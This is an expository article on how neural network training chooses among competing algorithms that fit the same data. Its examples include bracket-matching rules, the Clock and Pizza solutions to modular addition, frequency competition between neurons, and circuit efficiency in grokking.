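# Which algorithm does training select? Competing solutions in neural networks and how to predict the winner

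## What it means for training to select an algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Engineers choose the examples and the training method, but they do not write the algorithm, which is the series of steps the finished network uses to turn an input into an output. For many tasks, several different algorithms fit the examples equally well, and training selects the one that the finished network uses. This selection matters because two networks with equally low error on their training data can behave differently on inputs unlike any in that data (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

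In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to label strings of round brackets true or false. Two rules fit the training labels. EQUAL-COUNT labels a string true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. NESTED adds the condition that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string `(())` satisfies both rules, `(()` satisfies neither, and `())(` satisfies only EQUAL-COUNT. Half of the million training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could score perfectly by following either rule. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of these two kinds, but they fell into three clusters when tested on strings like `())(`. One cluster accepted nearly all of them, as EQUAL-COUNT requires, and another mostly rejected them,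 as NESTED requires. A small third cluster looked only at the first symbol and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket.

A network can represent a rule if some setting of its weights computes that rule. The networks with two or three layers could represent both EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED, since training produced each of them in some runs. Whether training finds a rule is a separate matter, and here it varied with the number of layers, the training settings and the random starting point. The two rules agree on every string in the training data, so something other than the error on that data must have determined which one a network learned. None of the 90 one-layer networks learned NESTED, but the runs alone do not show whether one layer cannot compute the rule or training merely fails to find it.

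### Function, algorithm and circuit

A function pairs inputs with outputs, and an algorithm is the sequence of intermediate quantities that leads from one to the other. Take exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One algorithm computes "at least one is true" and "both are true", and outputs true when the first holds and the second doesn't. Another computes "only the left is true" and "only the right is true", and outputs true when either holds. Both algorithms produce the same four-row table of answers through different intermediate values.

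A circuit is the set of neurons, connections and other components that carries out an algorithm in one network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components or the features they represent and whose edges are the flow of information between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the algorithm the "what" of an explanation and the circuit the "where".

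Networks can have circuits of different sizes even when there is little reason to think their algorithms differ, so a difference in circuit size is weak evidence of different algorithms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of internal units that carried the odd-or-even value had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The larger sets may just spread the same value over more units. Circuit size also depends on how strict a threshold the researcher sets. In one language model, the circuit size at a strict threshold went from two attention heads to three and back during the second half of training,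 while accuracy hardly changed.

Some competing algorithms give the same output on every possible input, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. Examples are the two routes to XOR, and the Clock and the Pizza, two known algorithms for modular addition. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain whose output probabilities are identical at a fixed delay after the input. Input–output trials at that delay give no evidence about which system is running, however many are run, but recording a single interior unit identifies it with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

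Other competitors, like the two bracket rules, agree only on the training distribution, and often only approximately. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found two solutions that both measured 100% accurate at sorting random lists of the training length. One of them fails on lists of consecutive integers, which random sampling almost never produces at that length. The two solutions therefore disagreed inside the training distribution, but too rarely to show up in the measured accuracy.

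### The parts of a transformer and of its training

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in toy tasks, single symbols. The embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with normalisation steps left out, layer ℓ computes

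$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Researchers call the running total *h* the residual stream. Because every component adds to it, one can ask what each component contributed.

The attention term moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position it can read from. The head then copies a weighted average of the values into the current position, with more weight on values whose keys better match the query. The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix.

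Depth is the number of layers. It limits how many sequential steps a network can take in a single pass, since a head can use another head's result only if that result is already in the residual stream. Width usually means *d*, the size of the vectors, but Li and colleagues use the word for the number of heads in each layer.

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, *w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where η sets the size of the step. Each step usually uses a small batch of examples, so the order of the data also affects the path the weights take. The seed is the random number that fixes the starting weights and sometimes the data order. Li and colleagues varied the two separately, with five sets of starting weights and three data orders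 for each combination of settings. Weight decay adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps pushing the weights towards zero after the network has fitted its data, so it favours solutions with small weights.

### How researchers identify a learned algorithm

When candidate algorithms disagree on some input, the easiest way to tell which one a network uses is to try that input. The brackets experiment uses this method. It requires a list of candidates in advance and assumes that the network does the same thing on strange inputs as on familiar ones. The networks that went by the first symbol violate that assumption. That heuristic gets only 75% accuracy on the training mixture, because it labels every true string correctly but only half of the false ones. These networks scored at least 99%, so they must have been using something better on familiar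 strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic comes from a circuit left over from early in training, which the network later suppressed only on familiar inputs.

Ablation removes or overwrites part of a network to test whether its behaviour depends on that part. In the sorting experiment, Gatmiry and colleagues deleted the second attention layer from each trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100% in some networks and fell to about zero in others, with hardly any in between, so the ablation divided them unusually clearly into two classes.

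Li and colleagues ablated the attention heads in the brackets networks by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were large and went in both directions. Two kinds of head had attention patterns that tracked where a string broke the nesting condition, and both were more common in networks that followed NESTED. After the ablation, networks with one kind followed NESTED less well, while networks with the other kind followed it better, so the second kind had been interfering with the rule that its presence predicted. If ablating a part doesn't change performance on familiar data, that is therefore poor evidence that the part does nothing, since other parts may compensate for it on that data.

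Probing looks for information in a network's activations, the internal values it computes for a given input, without changing them. A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers train to read some quantity from these activations. Levine explains that for the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table", a probe might read off that the subject is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

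Reading attention patterns by eye can also miss an ability that a model has, because the model may not show the expected pattern. Earlier work described a scheme in which attention imitates a stack, the data structure a programmer would use to match brackets. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that transformers trained to near-perfect accuracy on nested brackets do not typically show this pattern, and its theory predicts that even uniform attention can be enough for the task.

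Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information in an internal state. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In the odd-or-even task, He and colleagues ran a network separately on two sequences, one of which was the donor. In the other run, they overwrote a chosen set of units with their values from the donor run, then let the network continue on a common ending. If the final answer matches the one implied by the donor's beginning, those units carry the running odd-or-even value.

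Even this test does not guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as logic gates. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms, both passed the patching test perfectly, at a total of 159 placements in the network. XOR has only four input combinations, which constrain the explanation very little, and networks that had to learn several gates at once had fewer interpretations. Anyone who says that the problem disappears at scale still has to show it. Results from He and colleagues are more encouraging for narrower claims. In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims about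 circuits, at a stated error rate. But a claim that a few attention heads are enough to carry an answer does not identify the algorithm that produced it. The safest interpretation of "this network learned algorithm A" is that A passed tests that its named rivals failed.

### Three places where selection can happen

The starting weights can decide the outcome before training begins by putting a run nearer to one solution than to another. When Gatmiry and colleagues changed only the starting weights and kept the training data in the same order, they obtained both of their sorting solutions.

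Which algorithm training selects can also depend on how fast each one grows. Levine describes the deep linear network, a chain of matrices with nothing nonlinear between them, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved exactly in 2014. With two matrices and suitably aligned starting weights, each independent pattern in the data has a strength *s*, and the amount of it the network has learned, *a*, follows τ·d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*), where τ is a time constant. Growth is slow while *a* is near zero, then rapid, then levels off at *s*. The rapid phase comes earlier for stronger patterns, but the network eventually learns them all. An early solution shuts out a later one only when it removes the error that would have driven the later one's growth. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest something similar for sorting. They could influence which solution the network learned by making one layer's starting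 weights slightly larger, plausibly because larger weights give that layer larger gradients, so it develops structure first. If so, the starting weights affect the outcome through the speed of growth, which makes the two factors hard to separate.

Finally, training may still favor some solutions over others among those that already fit the data. Weight decay creates one such preference, and geometry creates another. Around a given solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and a lower λ means a larger region of near-optimal weights. Levine describes Watanabe's theorem, under which the solutions with the lowest λ take a growing share of the probability as data accumulate. The theorem covers Bayesian learning, which weighs all settings of the weights at once. Whether gradient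 descent behaves the same way is an open problem.

If a final preference is strong enough, long training should lead runs to the same algorithm wherever they started, whereas runs that differ only in seed should continue to differ if the start or the race decides. The brackets data fit neither account neatly. Both seed and weight decay affected the result, but weight decay pushed networks of one or three layers towards EQUAL-COUNT and networks of two layers towards NESTED, so it does not favour the same algorithm in every network.

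### Two-part description length

People often say that training prefers the simpler solution, and description length is one way to give that a meaning. Let H be a hypothesis, such as a rule for labelling strings, and D the data. The two-part description length is

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to write down the data for a reader who already has the hypothesis. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total. A rule that is too crude saves on the first term and pays on the second, because someone must list its mistakes. A table of memorised answers does the reverse.

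Suppose the reader has the million bracket strings used for training and needs their labels. Specifying the labels without any rule takes a million bits, one per label. A memorised table takes about as many, all of them in *L*(*H*). The first-symbol heuristic takes a line to state. It labels a quarter of the strings false, always correctly, and the rest true, correctly two times in three, so the corrections take about 690,000 bits. EQUAL-COUNT takes perhaps another line to state and needs no corrections.

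NESTED needs none either, so only *L*(*H*) can decide between the two rules that fit. *L*(*H*) depends on the language the rule is written in. In ordinary words NESTED is longer, because it is EQUAL-COUNT with a condition added, but it could be shorter in a language with a built-in instruction for matching brackets. For a neural network the relevant language is presumably the architecture, but there is no agreed way to count bits in it, so any test of description length as a predictor has to begin by choosing one. Watanabe's theorem offers a possible substitute. For *n* examples, its leading terms are a measure of fit, which grows in proportion to *n*, and a complexity penalty, λ log *n*. The sum has the same form as the two-part code, with the learning coefficient λ in place of the rule's length.

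## Modular addition: the Clock, the Pizza and the choice of frequencies

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. With a modulus *p* there are only *p*² sums, and small networks often learn to get all of them right. Researchers therefore have to examine more than a network's answers to tell which algorithm it uses.

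### Adding angles and averaging points

The two best-known algorithms both start by placing the numbers on a circle. The number *t* becomes the point

$$E_t = (\cos wt,\ \sin wt), \qquad w = 2\pi k/p,$$

where the whole number *k* is the frequency. With *k* = 1 the numbers sit in order, as on a clock. With a larger *k*, each step from *t* to *t* + 1 jumps *k* places around the circle. The network learns these positions during training, as part of its embedding.

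The Clock, which Nanda and colleagues identified in a one-layer transformer, adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb.$$

The network then compares this point with the point for each candidate answer *c*. The result is a score for each candidate, called a logit:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

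The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo *p*.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second algorithm, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, at half the angle of the answer. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, which explains the name Pizza. A midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, so the network has to ignore its sign as well as double its angle. Absolute values are enough for both jobs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* and never differs from it by more than 0.17. A network can easily build absolute values from ReLU, the common nonlinear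 function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting logits are

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \big|\cos(w(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

For 8 + 6 with *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, the point (−0.5, −0.866), and 6 is at 180°, the point (−1, 0). The Clock's products give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866. This is the point at 60°, the position of 2. The logit is 1 for the answer 2 and 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3.

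The Pizza uses the midpoint of the same two points, (−0.75, −0.433), which lies at 210° and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is 60° again, so the answer is also 2. The logit for 2 is 0.87, compared with 0.75 for 1 and 3. The sum 1 + 1 has the same answer, and its midpoint lies at 30°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side.

### Why opposite points defeat a single Pizza

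The Pizza's extra factor, the distance from the midpoint to the centre, is zero when the two numbers sit opposite each other. On the clock face 1 and 7 are at 30° and 210°, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9. The three sums modulo 12 are 8, 10 and 0, but the later layers receive the same point for all three pairs, and every candidate answer gets a logit of zero.

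Using several circles with different frequencies can fix this when the modulus is odd. Zhong and colleagues used *p* = 59, for which some pairs are nearly opposite but none exactly. The main circles in the Pizza network they examined most closely had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers 26 apart are nearly opposite on the circle with *k* = 17, where the extra factor falls to 0.03. For the same pair, the factor is 0.53 at *k* = 3 and 0.34 at *k* = 44, so the right answer still has the highest total logit. Extra circles would not help with 1 + 7 on a clock face, because every circle with an odd frequency gives zero for that sum and every circle with an even frequency gives 8 and 2 the same logit.

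The trained network also contained three companion circles, each with twice the frequency of a main one. Doubling the frequency puts nearly opposite numbers next to each other. If *w* is the main circle's frequency, the companion adds −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) to the logits. For 1 + 7 the first factor is 1, so the companion gives the right answer where the main circle gives none. Keeping only one circle cut accuracy to 32.8%, and keeping three gave 91.4%. The Clock network used for comparison needed only three circles to reach 100%. Removing only the companions from the embedding still left accuracy at 99.7%, so they mattered little by the end of training. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions form early to cover the main circles' weak spots and that weight decay later makes them less important.

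### Attention, width and the boundary between the two

The architecture had a large effect on which solution training selected in these experiments. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the 3,481 sums modulo 59 and kept the runs that answered all the remaining sums correctly. Model A had constant attention, in which every head gave both numbers the same fixed weight, and Model B had standard attention. Model A learned the Pizza and Model B learned the Clock, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse.

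This is probably because standard attention multiplies weights and values that both depend on the input, so it can compute the products that the Clock needs. With fixed weights, the attention layer can only add, and addition followed by ReLU suits the Pizza.

To classify networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two metrics. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to *a*'s embedding affects a logit in the same way as the same change to *b*'s. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients,

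$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right),$$

over a random set *S* of 100 triples. The Pizza depends only on *E_a* + *E_b*, so its two gradients are identical. For the Clock formula, the similarity on one circle works out as cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

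Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on *a* − *b*. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near zero means that the difference explains almost all of the logit's variation, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85, which implies that the difference accounts for at most 28% of the variance in Model B. A more direct check also classified Model A as a Pizza. With one circle isolated at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

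The researchers then moved gradually from one design to the other. They replaced each attention matrix *M* with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J,$$

where *J* is a matrix of ones and α, the attention rate, runs from 0 (Model A) to 1 (Model B). At a width of 128, networks changed from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply as α rose. When the width also varied, from 32 to 512, the boundary between the two was almost a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. That explanation fits the plot, but they did not test it separately. They did follow the line further out by training networks of width 1,024 with full attention, and after several tries they obtained one that met their definition of a Pizza.

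The boundary describes only a minority of the trained networks, because Zhong and colleagues plotted it for those that passed a test of circularity. The test checks whether each of the four largest directions of variation in the embedding is a wave of a single frequency. Only 34.31% of the successful one-layer networks passed, and the shares for two, three and four layers were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. The rest had embeddings that looked like lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the study of their algorithms to later work. The test may also reject some networks that use circles, because the standard method for finding the main directions can mix the frequencies of two circles that are about equally large. These shares are therefore best taken as lower limits on how many networks use circular embeddings. They also show that the Clock and the Pizza alone can explain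 little about the deeper networks.

### Are the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm?

Two later papers, which share some authors, dispute that these networks learned different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) make the milder claim in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows down the answer. A neuron responds to answers that lie near one another on the circle for its frequency, and only the correct answer fits well on all the circles. The comparison is approximate because a prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by.

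This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues model the logits as a sum of *m* waves with random frequencies. They prove that, with probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other by more than δ*m* whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where *n* is the modulus. For *n* = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and so did the number of frequencies in their trained networks. Architecture matters here too. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use all ⌊*n*/2⌋ frequencies, whereas adding a second layer or a learned embedding brings the number down sharply.

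McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can compute their features in very different ways, but treat them as two implementations of one abstract method. This method is a family of algorithms if an algorithm is defined as a sequence of intermediate quantities. Their method is compatible with the 2023 findings, but it does not predict which sums will be hard for a particular network.

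Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that both attention designs compute the same thing in the same way. They start from an assumption about the first layer after attention, which they call the simple-neuron model. Before the nonlinearity, each neuron there computes

$$N(a,b) = \cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R), \qquad \theta_t = 2\pi ft/n,$$

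with one frequency *f* and a phase shift for each input. McCracken and colleagues had found that this form fits first-layer neurons well in both transformers and simpler networks.

The theorem concerns all the neurons that share a frequency. Suppose the two phases are equal in each neuron, φ^L = φ^R = φ. The formula then becomes

$$N(a,b) = (\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi,$$

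so the whole group depends on just two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Over all sums, these points fill a disc. If the phases differ, the group depends on cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The Clock's point at angle θ_a + θ_b appears in neither case, because it requires products and simple neurons only add.

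Whether real networks are close to the disc or the torus therefore depends on their phases. A simple neuron with equal phases responds most strongly where *a* = *b*, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded where each neuron's response peaked in four architectures. Two used attention, one constant and one standard. The other two had no attention, and either added the embeddings or concatenated them (placed them side by side). The peaks lay mostly on or near *a* = *b* in every architecture except the one that concatenates. They compared the patterns of peaks using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical. It was 0.034 between the two attention networks and 0.289 between the two networks without attention.

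The paper's main text gives the size of this sample as 703 networks across the four architectures, but two appendices give 703 for each architecture, or 2,812 in all. The larger count fits better with the paper's mention of thousands of trained networks.

The most telling evidence comes from two networks that Zhong and colleagues trained and published, one as a Pizza and one as a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded both and, in each network, examined one group of neurons that shared a frequency. In both, two directions explained over 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc, whereas a pure Clock would have produced a circle.

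Much of the 2023 result still holds. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity over every possible triple, it clearly separated the two attention designs on average, with a discrepancy of 0.775, although neither metric classified every network correctly. They also found that some neurons in the standard-attention networks carry a product term of the kind the Clock uses, in addition to the simple-neuron terms, so they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. Their conclusion about simple addition is less settled. In the main text they place both attention designs close to the network that adds embeddings, but in an appendix they describe both as far from it on the 2023 metrics.

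They also did not retest the boundary. They trained networks only at the two ends of the attention scale, with different learning rates and weight decay for each end, and with settings unlike those of Zhong and colleagues. The boundary is still a measured change in how networks behave, and the disagreement is over what changes there. Most plausibly, both designs begin with the disc, and standard attention adds a varying amount of multiplication. Two details from 2023 fit this account. Model B's gradient symmetricity was 33%, well above the zero expected from a pure Clock, and a network with full attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded.

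The clearest difference between first-layer representations is now between networks that add the two embeddings and networks that concatenate them. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that this choice led to very different results in networks without attention.

### How frequencies compete inside a neuron

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the frequencies a network uses to its random starting weights. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, feeding each neuron the sum of the two inputs. In the trained networks, each neuron's input weights form a wave of a single frequency, and so do its output weights. The phases of the two waves, φ and ψ, satisfy ψ = 2φ.

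A neuron does not start out this way. Its random initial weights are a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. For each frequency, let *A* be the size of the wave in the input weights, *B* its size in the output weights, and *D* = 2φ − ψ the phase misalignment. While the weights are small, they follow

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\approx 2pAB\cos D, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt}\approx pA^2\cos D,$$
$$\frac{dD}{dt}\approx -\Big(4B+\frac{A^2}{B}\Big)p\sin D.$$

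The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for φ and ψ give a plus. No term in these equations links one frequency to another, so each evolves independently and they compete only in how quickly they grow. A frequency's amplitude grows fastest when its phases are aligned, and the larger the amplitude, the faster it grows. If the misalignment exceeds 90°, the amplitude shrinks until the phases have turned enough to bring the misalignment below 90°.

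The feedback turns small leads into large ones. For two frequencies that are already aligned, with *A* = √2 *B*, the equations reduce to d*B*/d*t* = 2*pB*². If one starts 10% smaller than the other, it has reached only nine times the larger one's starting size when the larger one becomes infinite. In a real network the approximation breaks down before then, but by that point the larger one is already much larger than the other.

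He, Wang and colleagues found experimentally that the winning frequency typically started with a comparatively large magnitude and a small misalignment. They proved only that when all frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. The proof also assumes very small starting weights, training on every possible sum, and a squaring function in place of ReLU. With ReLU, a neuron that starts with one frequency mostly keeps it, but some weight leaks into multiples of that frequency. When training covers only part of the sums, weight decay later prunes the losing frequencies, and explanations of grokking rely partly on this pruning.

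This result predicts the outcome for one neuron, but the network's accuracy depends on all of them. Different neurons end up with different frequencies, and in these networks every frequency had neurons tuned to it. This variety is useful because covering more frequencies can lower the loss. In 128-neuron networks that the researchers built by hand, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and practically zero with all 11.

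Even then, some of the Pizza's weakness remains. He, Wang and colleagues calculated the logits for a network with the squaring function and a perfect balance of frequencies and phases. For distinct inputs *x* and *y*, the logit for the correct answer *x* + *y* rises above the background, but the logits for the wrong answers 2*x* and 2*y* rise half as far. The network still answers correctly as long as its weights are large enough to make the gap between the correct and wrong logits decisive.

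### Changing the circuit while keeping the algorithm

The training method can also change how many neurons carry out a given algorithm. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. Their standard method used Adam, a common optimizer that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. To estimate how many neurons in the first hidden layer were in use, they took the size *a_j* of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed

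$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

This number is 256 if all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights, and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. Standard training gave about 154.

The researchers then changed one step of training, in a method they call credit equalization. A neuron's credit is the size of the gradient for its incoming weights. Before passing the gradients *g_j* to Adam, they rescaled them so that every neuron in the layer received the average credit $\bar g$:

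$$\tilde g_j = \bar g\,\frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert}.$$

The direction of each gradient stayed the same. The effective number of neurons rose from about 154 to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. A second measure, based on how much removing each neuron changed the correct logit, rose from 42% to 80% of the layer.

The explanation lies in how credit interacts with weight decay. In the standard setup, training adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales the total. For a neuron with little credit, decay makes up most of that total, so Adam amplifies the decay. Sager and colleagues tested this by rescaling only the decay for each neuron, which spread the circuit just as widely. When they equalized the gradients but kept each neuron's ratio of credit to decay unchanged, the circuit stayed concentrated.

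The rescaling has to treat each neuron separately. When groups of eight or more neurons shared one factor, almost nothing changed. Seven other optimizers that do not normalise each neuron separately also produced concentrated circuits. Nero, which does normalise each neuron separately, produced a circuit that used about 99% of the layer with default settings and no weight decay.

Unlike the race between frequencies, this effect does not depend on how training starts. Sager and colleagues switched on credit equalization in networks that had already learned the task with standard training. Within 300 epochs (passes through the training data), the effective count rose from 60% to over 95% of the layer, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. The learning rule therefore continues to affect a circuit after it has formed, and can reorganise it.

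The evidence that the algorithm stayed the same is good but incomplete. For both training methods, a sum of waves in *a* + *b* − *c*, fitted to the logits on the training sums, classified every held-out sum correctly. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for all the learning rules tested, far from the values for a Pizza. However, the waves explained only 57% of the variance in the logits under standard training and 42% under equalization. The equalized networks also relied on more frequencies. When only the six strongest input frequencies were kept, they classified 69% of the test sums correctly, compared with 86% for the standard networks.

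These networks also received the two inputs concatenated. In experiments by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, that design led to the torus and to high distance irrelevance under ordinary training, so a Pizza was unlikely from the start. It is an open question whether credit equalization could move a transformer near the attention boundary from one solution to the other.

Circuit size matters once the network is disturbed or retrained. The spread-out circuits tolerated random removal of neurons better. The concentrated ones adapted faster to subtraction, reaching 90% test accuracy after 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out circuits and 1,410 for networks trained from scratch. Nearly unused neurons accounted for about two thirds of the difference. The same mechanism appeared in a language model with 30 million parameters, where balancing the decay for each neuron reduced the share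 of nearly unused neurons from 24% to 1.3%.

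## Memorising and generalising circuits in grokking

The Clock and the Pizza both give correct answers to sums that were not in the training data. A network can also fit its training sums by memorising the answers, but this is little help with other sums. Small networks often memorise first and switch to a general solution much later. In 2021 Power and colleagues described networks that reached perfect accuracy on their training examples while still doing badly on held-out examples, and got those right only after much more training. They named this delayed generalisation grokking. It is puzzling that training replaces the memorised answers, since they already fit the training data.

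### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the explanation is how large the weights of each solution must be. They suppose that two families of circuits fit the training set, one that memorises it and one that computes a general rule (in their modular addition networks, the method based on waves). A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

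Efficiency matters because training with weight decay minimises a sum of two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term, the cross-entropy loss, is low when the network gives the right answers high probability. Once a network gets every training example right, scaling up all its logits lowers this loss further by making the right answers more probable. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which raise the second term, the weight penalty. A more efficient circuit achieves the same cross-entropy loss with a smaller penalty, so training can lower the total by strengthening that circuit and weakening the less efficient one.

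Varma and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised case. Each circuit *i* has a strength *s_i*, and *P_i* is its norm at strength 1, where all the circuits produce logits of the same average size. In a network with κ layers of weights, ReLU neurons and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by *c* multiplies the outputs by *c*^κ. A circuit at strength *s_i* therefore has norm *s_i*^{1/κ}*P_i*. If the circuits give identical logits on the training set, the cross-entropy depends only on their total strength, and the split between them affects only the penalty:

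$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i s_i^{2/\kappa}P_i^2.$$

When κ is 2 or more, the optimal split assigns all the strength to the circuit with the lowest *P_i*. When κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to $P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$. Taken literally, this means that one circuit should have all the strength in any network with at least two layers of weights. But real circuits may share weights and produce different logits, so the theorem mainly shows that both a single circuit and a mixture are possible outcomes.

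Efficiency explains why the general circuit wins. To explain why it wins late, Varma and colleagues add the assumption that training learns it more slowly. They tested both ideas together in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, in which training could change only the strength of each. The memorising table needed twice the norm of the general one, and κ was 1.2, for which the formula gives an optimal split of 8 to 1 in favour of the general table. Each strength was the product of two numbers, so a small starting value for one number slowed the growth of the other. The general table showed no noticeable growth until around step 2,500, then replaced the memorising one. When the general table needed the larger norm instead, test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking,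 but not that real networks meet them.

### The critical dataset size

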